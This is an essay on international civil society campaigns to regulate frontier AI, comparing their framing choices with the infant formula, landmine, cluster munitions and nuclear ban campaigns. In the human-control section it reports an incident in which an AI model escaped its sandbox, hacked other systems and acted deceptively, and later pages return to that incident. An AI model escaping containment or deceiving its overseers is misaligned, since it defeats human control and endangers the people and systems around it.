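| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers | More than 200 |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | Researchers at two US think tanks | 141 |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October) | MAP-AI, a project run from Delhi and by the Global Network Initiative | 84, mostly from outside the West |

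All four groups of signatories worried about the pace of AI development and wanted independent oversight, and three of the four wanted shared standards. But the organisers worked separately, few people signed more than one letter, and Pielemeier sees a serious lack of coordination.

His initiative helps run MAP-AI, which aims to bring such groups together, so he has some interest in finding them disconnected. The small overlap in names is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a letter from company employees and one from academics and charities in poorer countries would share few names even if their organisers were in regular contact.

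Civil society groups are pursuing several parallel efforts to restrict AI. On 17 June, organisations and individuals condemned the use of AI in military targeting, according to Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* puts their number at more than 200, including Amnesty. On 24 September, CeSIA and two other safety organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Five days later, the moratorium's signatories made nearly the same demand in a separate text. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* reports that online video creators with over 300 million subscribers between them are also collecting signatures for a global slowdown, and that the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers.

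Civil society organising on AI looks like several networks joined by a few brokers. One consists of rights organisations, and the moratorium's signatories link their text to the June statement on warfare. Another consists of safety groups and their American allies, and a third consists of professional evaluators. Carpenter's finding about issues that cross many fields would predict something like this, since each field can adopt the part of AI it recognises. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen would probably see organisations competing to claim a newly prominent issue.

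Some of the separation between groups that work on present harms and AI safety groups reflects real disagreement. The first fear that attention to extinction will draw concern away from people whom AI is already hurting, and that it flatters companies by making their products sound powerful. Safety groups reply that a loss of control could be irreversible and would harm everyone, including those people. Experiments can test whether hearing about one kind of risk makes the public care less about the other, but how funders and officials divide their attention is harder to observe. MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance* takes a middle position. It welcomes the new concern about extreme risks, provided that this reinforces rather than displaces work on documented harms, such as biased outputs and the exploitation of data workers.

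MAP-AI's signatories also disagree with the moratorium's supporters about the remedy. They prefer many connected initiatives to one comprehensive treaty with a global regulator, and want safeguards against "inappropriate government action". That caution makes sense for groups whose own governments censor them, because a state that can stop dangerous models could use the same power against any model it finds inconvenient.

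Groups from poorer countries are also concerned about ownership. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), two coalitions with 45 and 26 member organisations told the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July that AI had strengthened "neocolonial structures of development", and that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. A moratorium would not change who owns those data centres, and might even benefit the owners if it preserved their lead over newcomers. Many UN member states share these groups' complaint, so the groups could be valuable allies for the safety camp, but probably only if the shared demands address the concentration of ownership.

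### Radicals and moderates

Having several networks may be useful. An extreme demand can make a moderate one look reasonable, which sociologists call the "radical flank effect". A government that rejects a global halt still has to respond to public worry, and it could act on the evaluators' letters instead. Independent testing is also the moratorium's first condition, so the moderate request is a step towards the radical one. The two sides also need different skills. Tallberg and colleagues found that access was the best predictor of NGOs' reported influence at international bodies, and an organisation that wants to shut down an industry will struggle to get a seat on its technical committees.

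The uranium campaign divided its work in a similar way. It kept demanding a ban but also presented the issue as one of military transparency and "toxic remnants of war", which let organisations help without endorsing a ban. Weir hoped even the Red Cross might take up the broader environmental theme.

This works only if the moderates' request is a step toward what the radicals want. MAP-AI's advice against a comprehensive treaty came three days after the call for a binding international agreement, and a government that wants neither could quote each group against the other. Companies could also accept outside evaluators on terms that suit them and present the matter as settled. To prevent this, the groups would have to agree on which partial measures they will all refuse to call a solution, though they need not sign the same letter.

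## How the harm is framed

Framing means presenting a problem so that people see its cause, victims and remedy in a particular way. Suppose a teenager kills himself after months of talking to a chatbot. Campaigners could blame a defective product, which suggests a remedy in product safety law; a failing mental health service, which suggests more therapists; or a race between companies to release AI too early, which suggests limits on the companies. Campaigners who work across borders have fewer options, because their frame has to make sense in many countries.

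### What makes a frame strong

Keck and Sikkink think that bodily harm to vulnerable people is the kind of issue that crosses cultures best. It makes a stronger frame when a short causal chain connects the harm to whoever is responsible. Torture is an easy case, since a guard hurts a prisoner and a government employs the guard. Hunger that follows a fall in export prices is harder, because thousands of traders, farmers and ministers share the responsibility. A remedy that can be stated in one sentence also helps, since groups in ten countries can then make the same demand without renegotiating it. These are tendencies rather than requirements; the campaign against autonomous weapons, for example, began without any victims.

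Grafting means attaching a new rule to one that people already accept. Price counts its usefulness among the most powerful findings in the books he reviewed. For example, a norm against extrajudicial killings developed quickly once they were on the international agenda, because governments had already agreed on the human rights standards behind it. However campaigners word their case, they can't choose which rules a country already accepts. In some countries, opponents dismiss campaigns for women's rights as Western cultural imperialism.

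Campaigners can also try to reverse the burden of proof, so that people who want to continue a practice have to justify it. Normally, people who want to stop a practice have to show that it does harm. Landmine campaigners reversed the burden when they pushed armies to show why they still needed the weapon. Most countries do the same by law for medicines, which a company can't sell until it has shown that they are safe and effective. The reversal matters most where evidence is scarce, because whoever has the burden of proof loses when nobody knows the answer.

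### The infant formula campaign

The infant formula campaign is a closer precedent for AI than most because it targeted an industry. In 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a report on how companies sold powdered milk in poor countries. According to *Breastfeeding, first-food systems and corporate power*, this and other reports linked aggressive marketing to a worldwide decline in breastfeeding and to infant deaths in several countries. Many mothers had only dirty water to mix with the powder, or used too little powder to make a tin last longer.

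Poverty and bad water were therefore causes too. The campaigners shortened the causal chain by focusing on what the companies controlled, such as free samples and company-paid nurses who recommended formula to new mothers. A mother who stopped breastfeeding to use the samples might soon have no milk of her own. When a Swiss group translated the report under the title "Nestlé Kills Babies", Nestlé sued. The court ruled against the activists in 1976 but advised the company to change its marketing.

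Nestlé took little notice, and on 4 July 1977 the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT) launched a boycott in Minneapolis, according to the campaign archive Commons Library. By 1978 the boycott had spread to Australia, Canada and New Zealand. INFACT demanded that Nestlé "immediately stop all promotion of infant formulas in developing nations".

Campaigners also lobbied the World Health Organization (WHO) to write marketing rules, and the industry tried to weaken the draft. *Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power* describes how the industry's trade council hired a former WHO assistant director-general to lobby WHO officials. The council told the WHO's board that the draft was "irrelevant and unworkable". Several dairy-producing countries, including the United States and Nestlé's home country, Switzerland, rejected early versions.

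In May 1981 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes. McGraw Hill's *Nestle The Infant Formula Controversy* reports that 118 states endorsed it, three abstained and only the United States voted against, though it also gives the vote as 114 to 1. *What could infant and young child nutrition learn from sweatshops?* lists what the code rules out, including promotion to the public, free samples for mothers, gifts to health workers and the use of company-paid nurses. But *The implementation Process of the International Code of Marketing* (2024) explains that the code does not bind companies by itself, because the Assembly adopted it as a recommendation rather than a regulation.

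That same month, Nestlé announced it would support the code, and then waited for individual countries to pass their own versions. The boycott continued until the company reached an agreement with campaigners in 1984. Nestlé had also set up a commission to check whether it was following the code. Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, credit the commission with settling the controversy, but Edmund Muskie, a former American senator, had chaired the commission. INFACT's leaders shifted their campaigning to nuclear weapons production in 1985, and the staff who worked on formula split off the next year, according to *Action for Corporate Accountability*. Campaigners resumed the boycott in 1988.

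The International Baby Food Action Network, which grew out of the campaign, later examined 12 companies in 67 countries and produced 150 pages of violations, as Reuters Events' *World Health Organisation rules on infant milk formula are still flouted* reported. The network is a campaign group, and a page count does not show how often companies break the rules, but compliance was clearly far from complete. Some companies have also argued that the code applies only to poorer countries, according to *WIC's promotion of infant formula in the United States*.

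The campaign affected rules more than conduct. It gave governments a text on which some built national policies. Doctors also broadly agreed that breast milk was better, an advantage AI campaigners lack on their largest claim, since AI researchers disagree about how likely extinction is.

### Four frames for frontier AI

AI campaigners mostly use four frames, which differ a good deal on these criteria.

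| Frame | Victims | Causal chain | Accepted rule to graft onto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Children who use chatbots | Short: a company designs a chatbot and a child uses it | Convention on the Rights of the Child, product safety law |
| Jobs | Workers, especially new ones | Longer: a developer sells a model, an employer adopts it and then hires fewer people | Labour law on consultation and dismissal |
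| Human control | Anyone an AI system harms by acting outside its instructions | Fairly short after an incident, long for future systems | Liability for what one operates, human oversight duties in the EU AI Act |
| Extinction | Everyone, but nobody so far | Long and disputed | The precautionary principle in environmental law |

**Child safety** is the strongest of these. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, more than 50 organisations and experts called for ten measures to protect children, as Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) reported. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights group, coordinated the statement, and Amnesty joined it. One measure, "precertification", would reverse the burden of proof by requiring companies to show that systems affecting children are safe before selling them.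 The statement also uses grafting explicitly, presenting the ten measures as ways to carry out duties governments have already accepted under the Convention on the Rights of the Child and other UN texts.

Governments responded quickly to this frame. On the second day of the dialogue, 17 countries and six UN bodies launched their own coalition on children's rights and AI, also based on the Convention (Global Issues, *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the 17. The United States is also the only UN member that has not ratified the Convention, so appeals to it are weakest in the country with most of the leading developers. American campaigners would do better to use product safety law.

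In a consultation of more than 1,100 children from 49 countries, their own biggest concern was algorithms that spread fake information, which 68 per cent named. This harm is real, but it is not bodily and has a longer causal chain.

Job losses affect more people, but it is harder to say who is responsible. The company that trains a model is rarely the one that dismisses workers, and no widely accepted rule forbids labour-saving technology. There is also no single obvious remedy, since campaigners could ask for retraining, shorter hours, a tax or a ban.

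**Human control** became easier to explain in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Campaigners call this the Hugging Face incident, after a platform for sharing AI models. They could now name a company and point to something that had already happened. Another version of the frame concerns which people control AI. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a study of British public opinion, found that reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only frame tested that appealed to both Green voters on the left and Reform voters on the populist right. This version has a very short causal chain, but it points towards rules on ownership and competition, which would not necessarily make a model safer.

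**Extinction** would be the worst harm, but it is the weakest frame on these criteria because explaining it takes several steps of argument about systems that do not exist yet. The best-known attempt at grafting is a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and executives ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison makes the risk sound as serious as those two, but it provides no rule to extend to AI. The precautionary principle may be a better graft. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

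Warnings about uncontrollable machines can also draw attention away from the people who built them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms can lead institutions to overstate its independence and obscure the human decisions behind it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a pilot survey of 250 people in which two definitions of AI as a way of detecting patterns in data made people less inclined to see it as sentient. One defined AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". That wording still allows people to be held responsible, but it poorly describes a model that breaks out of its sandbox. Safety groups need to describe both what the system did and who decided to build and run it.

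### What experiments on AI messages have found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms, as rights groups fear. Its three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

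| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after adjustment for the number of tests.*

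The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and in the first study they also raised concern about immediate harms. Only the −0.42 effect in Study 2 suggested distraction from those harms. It narrowly missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. This is good evidence against the fear that extinction warnings reduce people's concern about immediate harms. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about all of them, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which to fund.

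*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also scored well, and their scores were the most consistent. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, but ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

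This method ranks messages, so even the winning one might not move anyone to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received message about AI as a therapist pulled down the whole mental health average. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children therefore look like the safer theme for a campaign, even though jobs scored higher. The researchers come mostly from organisations that campaign or advise on AI, and they favour starting with everyday harms.

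In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first-round script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second-round script replaced the warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident, which most listeners had not heard of, and they stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

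Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other passages between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. The result still fits the theory, because the incident made what had been a prediction an actual event. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to convince everyone of the worst case to win support for rules that address it.

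Longer exposure may help too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The survey had no comparison group, and people who attend such an event are already unusually worried, so the results can suggest little more than a larger effect on newcomers.

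Politicians may also respond differently from the public. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, argues that extinction is the frame least likely to mobilise people. Yet ControlAI has won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians for a campaign that warns of extinction. A legislator in a private meeting has more time to follow a long causal argument than someone scrolling past a petition.

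Support for a ban also depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57 per cent of American voters supported banning a local data centre that would operate without AI-specific rules. Support fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. A government can therefore weaken support for a moratorium by offering regulation instead.

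### National competition and economic benefit

Opponents of regulation also have a strong frame, which is national competition. The victims are the citizens of whichever country falls behind, the culprit is a rival government, and the remedy is to let domestic companies move fast. Supporters can link this frame to national security, which governments already treat as a reason for exceptions to other rules. The frame also puts the burden of proof back on campaigners, who have to explain why a safety rule is worth the risk of falling behind.

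American companies have used this frame effectively. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development with American values, and that several senators then made the same link. An IBM executive asked senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "the technology itself", which would leave the training of frontier models unregulated. The argument appeals to both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both speaking of beating China at a hearing in May 2025.

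Campaigners sometimes accidentally reinforce the framing of AI development as a race. In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) analysed 300,000 words about AI from politicians, companies, advocates and others in the EU, Britain and the United States. Metaphors of a journey, a race, a war or a building project dominated, and Stone concludes that industry chooses its frames deliberately while advocates do not. A campaigner who asks a government to slow down in the AI race accepts that there is a race. This can weaken the request, because most people who think they are in a race want to win it.

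The framing of AI as a national competition can spread without an international network, because each side's version strengthens the other's. Evangelista found something similar in the Cold War, when hard-liners in Moscow and Washington tacitly helped justify each other's policies. In his account, contact between private citizens on the two sides eventually weakened this tacit alliance. For AI, the most direct answer is an agreement that binds both the United States and China. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

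Promises of economic benefit were less persuasive in the same groups. Participants did not believe many of the claims about longer lives, abundant food and growth, and they rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. But the AI industry may still persuade finance ministers who want investment.

### When an easy frame wins a narrow rule

The main objection to campaigns that lead with harm to children or jobs is that the resulting rule may miss the largest risks. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such campaigns could get no further than age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without improving governments' ability to oversee AI. In the formula from the section on measuring influence, such a frame raises the chance of a rule but may reduce the share of the relevant activity the rule covers.

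The hope is that outrage over chatbot-related suicides could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, and that governments could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. One comparison is the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into environmental policy, though it is meant as a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

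Precertification, which would require proof that "systems affecting children" are safe, could reach many frontier models because children use general-purpose chatbots. But an examiner who checks how a model responds to a distressed 13-year-old learns almost nothing about whether it can break into computer networks or help build a more dangerous successor. A test before sale also comes too late for a model that escapes during development, and would not cover one that a company uses only internally.

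Campaigners can reduce this problem through the wording of the law. A child safety bill could create an inspectorate with the power to examine any frontier model, including unreleased ones, and to add new tests without returning to parliament. These powers would make the bill harder to pass, because companies would see what they were for. They could also divide the coalition, since a children's charity may reasonably prefer a narrow law this year to a broad one that fails.

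## Treaties made with willing states: landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Campaigners need governments to turn their demands into international law, however well they frame a harm. Many arms control talks require consensus, so any state can block the outcome. Since the 1990s, campaigners and sympathetic governments have got around this requirement three times, in much the same way.

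First, states discuss a weapon in a forum that decides by consensus, where the countries that rely on it block a ban. Then a small core group of governments, working with campaigners, starts separate talks in which no country has a veto. Campaigners supply evidence, comment on drafts and press undecided governments at home. The participants adopt a treaty without the major military powers. Campaigners hope that the stigma of using a weapon most countries have banned will restrain the states that stayed out.

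The last step matters most for AI, because the United States and China usually stay out of such treaties. It also determines whether these treaties are the "hollow victories" Price asked about.

### The landmine campaign

An antipersonnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, which can happen decades after a war ends. In 1992 six organisations from France, Germany, Britain and the United States founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). By 1998, when Price published *Reversing the Gun Sights*, an influential study of the campaign, about 1,000 NGOs from more than 60 countries had joined.

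Some of the founders had cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs in countries like Cambodia, so they could describe the injuries first-hand. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000) credits NGOs with putting a ban on the international agenda by teaching the public that mines were of little use to armies and did enormous harm to civilians. Some of the evidence was unsound. When the ICBL won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the committee wrote that there were probably more than a hundred million mines in the ground, but a report the next year called the UN's similar estimate exaggerated. The mistake did the campaign little visible harm, perhaps because its case rested on injured people whom any journalist could meet.

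The consensus forum was a 1980 UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons, which already restricted mines. Its members met in Vienna in September 1995 to review the rules, but the talks on mines failed. The talks resumed in Geneva and ended in May 1996, after Pakistan dropped its objections. The members agreed to modest new limits that still let armies use mines. But campaigners had used the meetings to publish a list of governments that supported a total ban, and by the end it included about forty.

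Canada then invited these governments to Ottawa. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 50 states and 24 observers attended the conference in October 1996. As it closed, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Most of the diplomats had no warning of this invitation. The deadline meant each government would soon have to say publicly whether it supported a ban. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and several others formed the core group, and Austria wrote the first draft.

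At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could decide. The United States presented five demands as a single package:

- an exception for mines in Korea
- a delay before the treaty took effect
- a changed definition of an antipersonnel mine
- more intensive verification
- a right to withdraw in a national emergency.

Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the treaty until the other governments met its demands. In Oslo they refused, and the United States stayed out. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. Members promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and the treaty allows no reservations.

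### Why governments signed

Price gives two main reasons, persuasion and imitation. Campaigners tied the ban to older rules, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians and the taboo on chemical weapons. They also asked armies to prove that they needed mines. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940 and concluded that mines had rarely made much military difference. The Red Cross was already campaigning for a ban, so its study wasn't neutral, but armies had little systematic research to counter it. Also in 1996, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

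Governments imitated one another because they wanted to be seen in good company. Belgium passed the first national ban on landmines in 1995, and others followed, often just before an international meeting. South Africa announced its ban days before a campaign conference in Mozambique. This mattered in Africa because South Africa had been the continent's major producer of mines and had used them extensively in neighbouring countries. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* describes campaigners playing "leadership games", encouraging influential politicians and states to take the lead.

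The British case shows how hard it is to separate these influences from others. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared Angolan minefield in January 1997, and newspapers around the world printed the photographs. In May, three weeks after winning power, the Labour government announced that Britain would give up its mines. The campaign had made the decision popular, but the previous government had been more reluctant, and Labour's victory had other causes. Price later raised the same doubt about the 1990s as a whole.

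Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security, reply that the signatories gave up little. On their account, countries that thought they needed mines didn't sign. Russia wanted mines for its borders and nuclear plants, the United States for Korea, and India and Pakistan for their security. The signatories faced no invasion or had better weapons, so the treaty only recorded what they already wanted.

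Price answers that what governments wanted had changed. Until the early 1990s, armies almost everywhere treated mines as a cheap and ordinary weapon. Nothing about warfare in the next five years made mines much less useful, yet dozens of governments changed their minds. Several, including Canada's, had to overcome reluctant defence ministries, which suggests that their militaries still saw value in mines.

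Price is persuasive about how governments changed their minds, but the realists may still be right that governments can be persuaded to give up only weapons of modest value. The two views also predict different responses when a member feels threatened again. If the landmine treaty changed what governments wanted, most should stay in it, but if it only reflected their interests in a decade when they felt little threat, they should leave. No member withdrew for more than twenty-five years.

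### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Campaigners repeated the approach twice, first against cluster munitions and then against nuclear weapons. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted** | September 1997 | May 2008 | July 2017 |
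| **Early support** | 122 signatures | 94 signatures | 122 votes |
| **Among the leading states** | Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa | Norway, Ireland, Austria, New Zealand | Austria, Mexico, Ireland, South Africa |
| **Among those outside** | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | The same five and Israel | All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies |
| **What members gave up** | Weapons many of them held | Weapons some of them held | Weapons none of them held |

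The cluster munitions campaign followed the landmine model closely. Israel had fired so many of these weapons into southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war that the UN thought up to a million bomblets lay unexploded. That November, members of the same 1980 convention could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo instead.

The hardest argument was over newer bomblets that are supposed to destroy themselves if they fail to explode. Britain wanted to keep one type, which its manufacturer said failed about 1 per cent of the time. Norwegian researchers and bomb disposal experts counted duds in Lebanon and estimated that the real rate there was closer to 10 per cent. Their finding made an exception for such bomblets much harder to defend, and Britain agreed to give the weapon up during the final talks in Dublin. Campaigners also had to accept that treaty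 members could fight alongside countries that still use cluster munitions, because America's allies would not otherwise have signed.

The nuclear campaign used the same procedure. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, food supplies and hospitals, which moved the discussion away from deterrence. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations under its own rules, which let a majority decide. The nuclear powers boycotted the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, because its parliament insisted after the peace organisation PAX had collected signatures. It cast the only vote against the treaty. On the day of the vote, Britain, France and the United States announced that they never intended to join.

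No nuclear-armed state has joined since. Almost every country that joined had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so the treaty did not remove any warheads. The realist reply therefore applies fully here. The campaigners expected the nuclear powers to refuse, and argued that a ban would slowly make the weapons less respectable, so the case for this treaty depends almost entirely on its effect on states that have not joined.

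### What non-members have done

According to Global Rift, even the major non-members largely avoided using landmines for years. This is fair to the United States, which has hardly used them since 1991, but it overstates the restraint of others. In 1999, two years after the treaty was signed in Ottawa, Russia used mines in Chechnya and dropped them in northern Georgia. India and Pakistan laid large numbers along their border during their 2001–2002 standoff.

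Even the American record is hard to attribute to the treaty. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, when the international campaign had barely begun, although American campaigners and Senator Patrick Leahy had pushed for this. It then mostly fought abroad with overwhelming air power, which gave it few reasons to lay minefields. It abandoned its restraint when an ally wanted mines. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report on the treaty by the ICBL and its sister campaign on cluster munitions, records two American transfers of mines to Ukraine, which Washington announced in November and December 2024.

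The evidence on production is more encouraging. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC still lists 12 as producers, all of them outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively making or developing them. The decline may be due more to lost sales than to shame, because making mines for export is much less profitable when some 160 countries stop buying them.

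ICBL-CMC found that Russia and Myanmar used mines extensively between mid-2024 and October 2025, and cited reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders. Most other non-members apparently laid none, but most of them were at peace. Governments tend to deny using mines, which suggests that their use carries a stigma. When Thailand accused Cambodia, a member, of laying mines along their disputed border in 2025, Cambodia rejected the charge.

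Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, are a large part of the remaining problem. Improvised mines caused more of the casualties recorded in 2024 than any other type of device. In 2025 mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar, which has never joined the treaty, had the most victims.

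The pattern is similar for cluster munitions. The last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and blamed falling orders and the political climate. Stigma seems to have influenced the company's decision. But Russia used the weapons heavily in Ukraine from 2022, Ukraine used them too, and in July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine its old stocks. Several American allies in the treaty said they disapproved, but the deliveries continued.

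The evidence of stigma is weaker for nuclear weapons. In January 2018 the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, said it would sell its shares in companies that help make them, citing changing attitudes in society, including internationally. In November 2022, after Russia had hinted that it might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the G20 group of large economies called such threats inadmissible. Campaigners claim some credit because members of the ban treaty had condemned nuclear threats that June, but China and India had their own reasons to want Russia to ease tensions. All nine nuclear powers have kept their arsenals and are modernising them.

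### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the landmine treaty faced the test that the realist argument had implied. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave, citing the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025). The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) calls the withdrawals a historic first for the treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

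Russia's use of mines had changed the military argument. In 2023 its deep minefields in southern Ukraine slowed a Ukrainian counter-offensive that had Western tanks and months of preparation. After that, one could reasonably doubt that the Red Cross study still applied to a country expecting a Russian invasion.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound by the treaty until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, which ICBL-CMC call unlawful. They also found increasing signs that Ukraine had used mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale remains unclear. The emergency exit that the United States had demanded in Oslo would have made Ukraine's decision legal, but it would also have weakened the promise, since armies want mines mainly in emergencies.

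The countries that left have since gone further. Estonia's parliament lifted a ban on moving antipersonnel mines across the country in October 2026, according to Ukrinform's *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін* (2026). Finland plans to buy a million mines, roughly the number it destroyed after joining the treaty. Overton (2026) criticises the plan in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, written on behalf of a British charity that studies armed violence.

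Campaigners have had little success against any of this. In 2025 they hung a banner in front of the UN's offices in Geneva asking the five countries to stay. The following October, according to Perttula's *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (2026), they wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop Finland and Poland from buying mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged members to condemn the withdrawals loudly, but ICBL-CMC describe other members' public reaction as "relatively muted". Most of the governments best placed to shame Finland and Poland are their European allies, who want them to be able to defend themselves. Leaving as a group probably also made it less embarrassing for each country. The imitation that Price described can evidently lead states to leave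 a treaty as well as to join one.

The landmine treaty lost several of the members whose conduct it affected most, although the five countries that left were only 3 per cent of the membership. Tonga gives up nothing by promising not to lay mines, whereas Finland has a land border with Russia of more than 1,300 kilometres. The campaign had also taken longer to persuade these five countries than most other members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland only in 2012.

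Some evidence counts against the realist view, however. Norway, which helped lead the original negotiations and borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty, as have most other NATO members that joined. Lebanon, which has a dangerous border, joined on 1 May 2026, soon after the last withdrawal, according to The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data June 2026* (2026). That brought the total to 162 members. Some of the treaty's effects will also last whatever governments decide next. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and a country that wants to rebuild its stock has to buy new ones and wait for delivery.

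Persuasion and imitation can therefore bring governments into a treaty that slightly weakens their defences, as long as those governments don't expect to need the weapon soon. They are much less able to keep a government in the treaty when it fears a rival that never joined. Many officials in Washington and Beijing already see AI as a contest with a dangerous rival, so a frontier AI treaty that bound only one of the two countries would face this problem from the start.

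### What made the route work

The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns targeted weapons that most governments could do without. Campaigners could therefore challenge generals to prove they needed these weapons, which the generals had trouble doing. Nuclear powers answer the same challenge by pointing to deterrence, and evidence about burns and radiation has not changed their position. Governments value frontier AI for intelligence, cyber operations and economic growth, which makes it much more like nuclear weapons than landmines.

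Victims also helped the campaigns. Amputees met delegates at the negotiations, and diplomats who had just spoken to one found it harder to defend the weapons on grounds of military convenience. The nuclear campaign had survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests, whose testimony helped win over governments without nuclear weapons. Some victims of AI could do the same, such as the families of teenagers who died after using chatbots, but the catastrophes that safety groups fear most have no victims yet.

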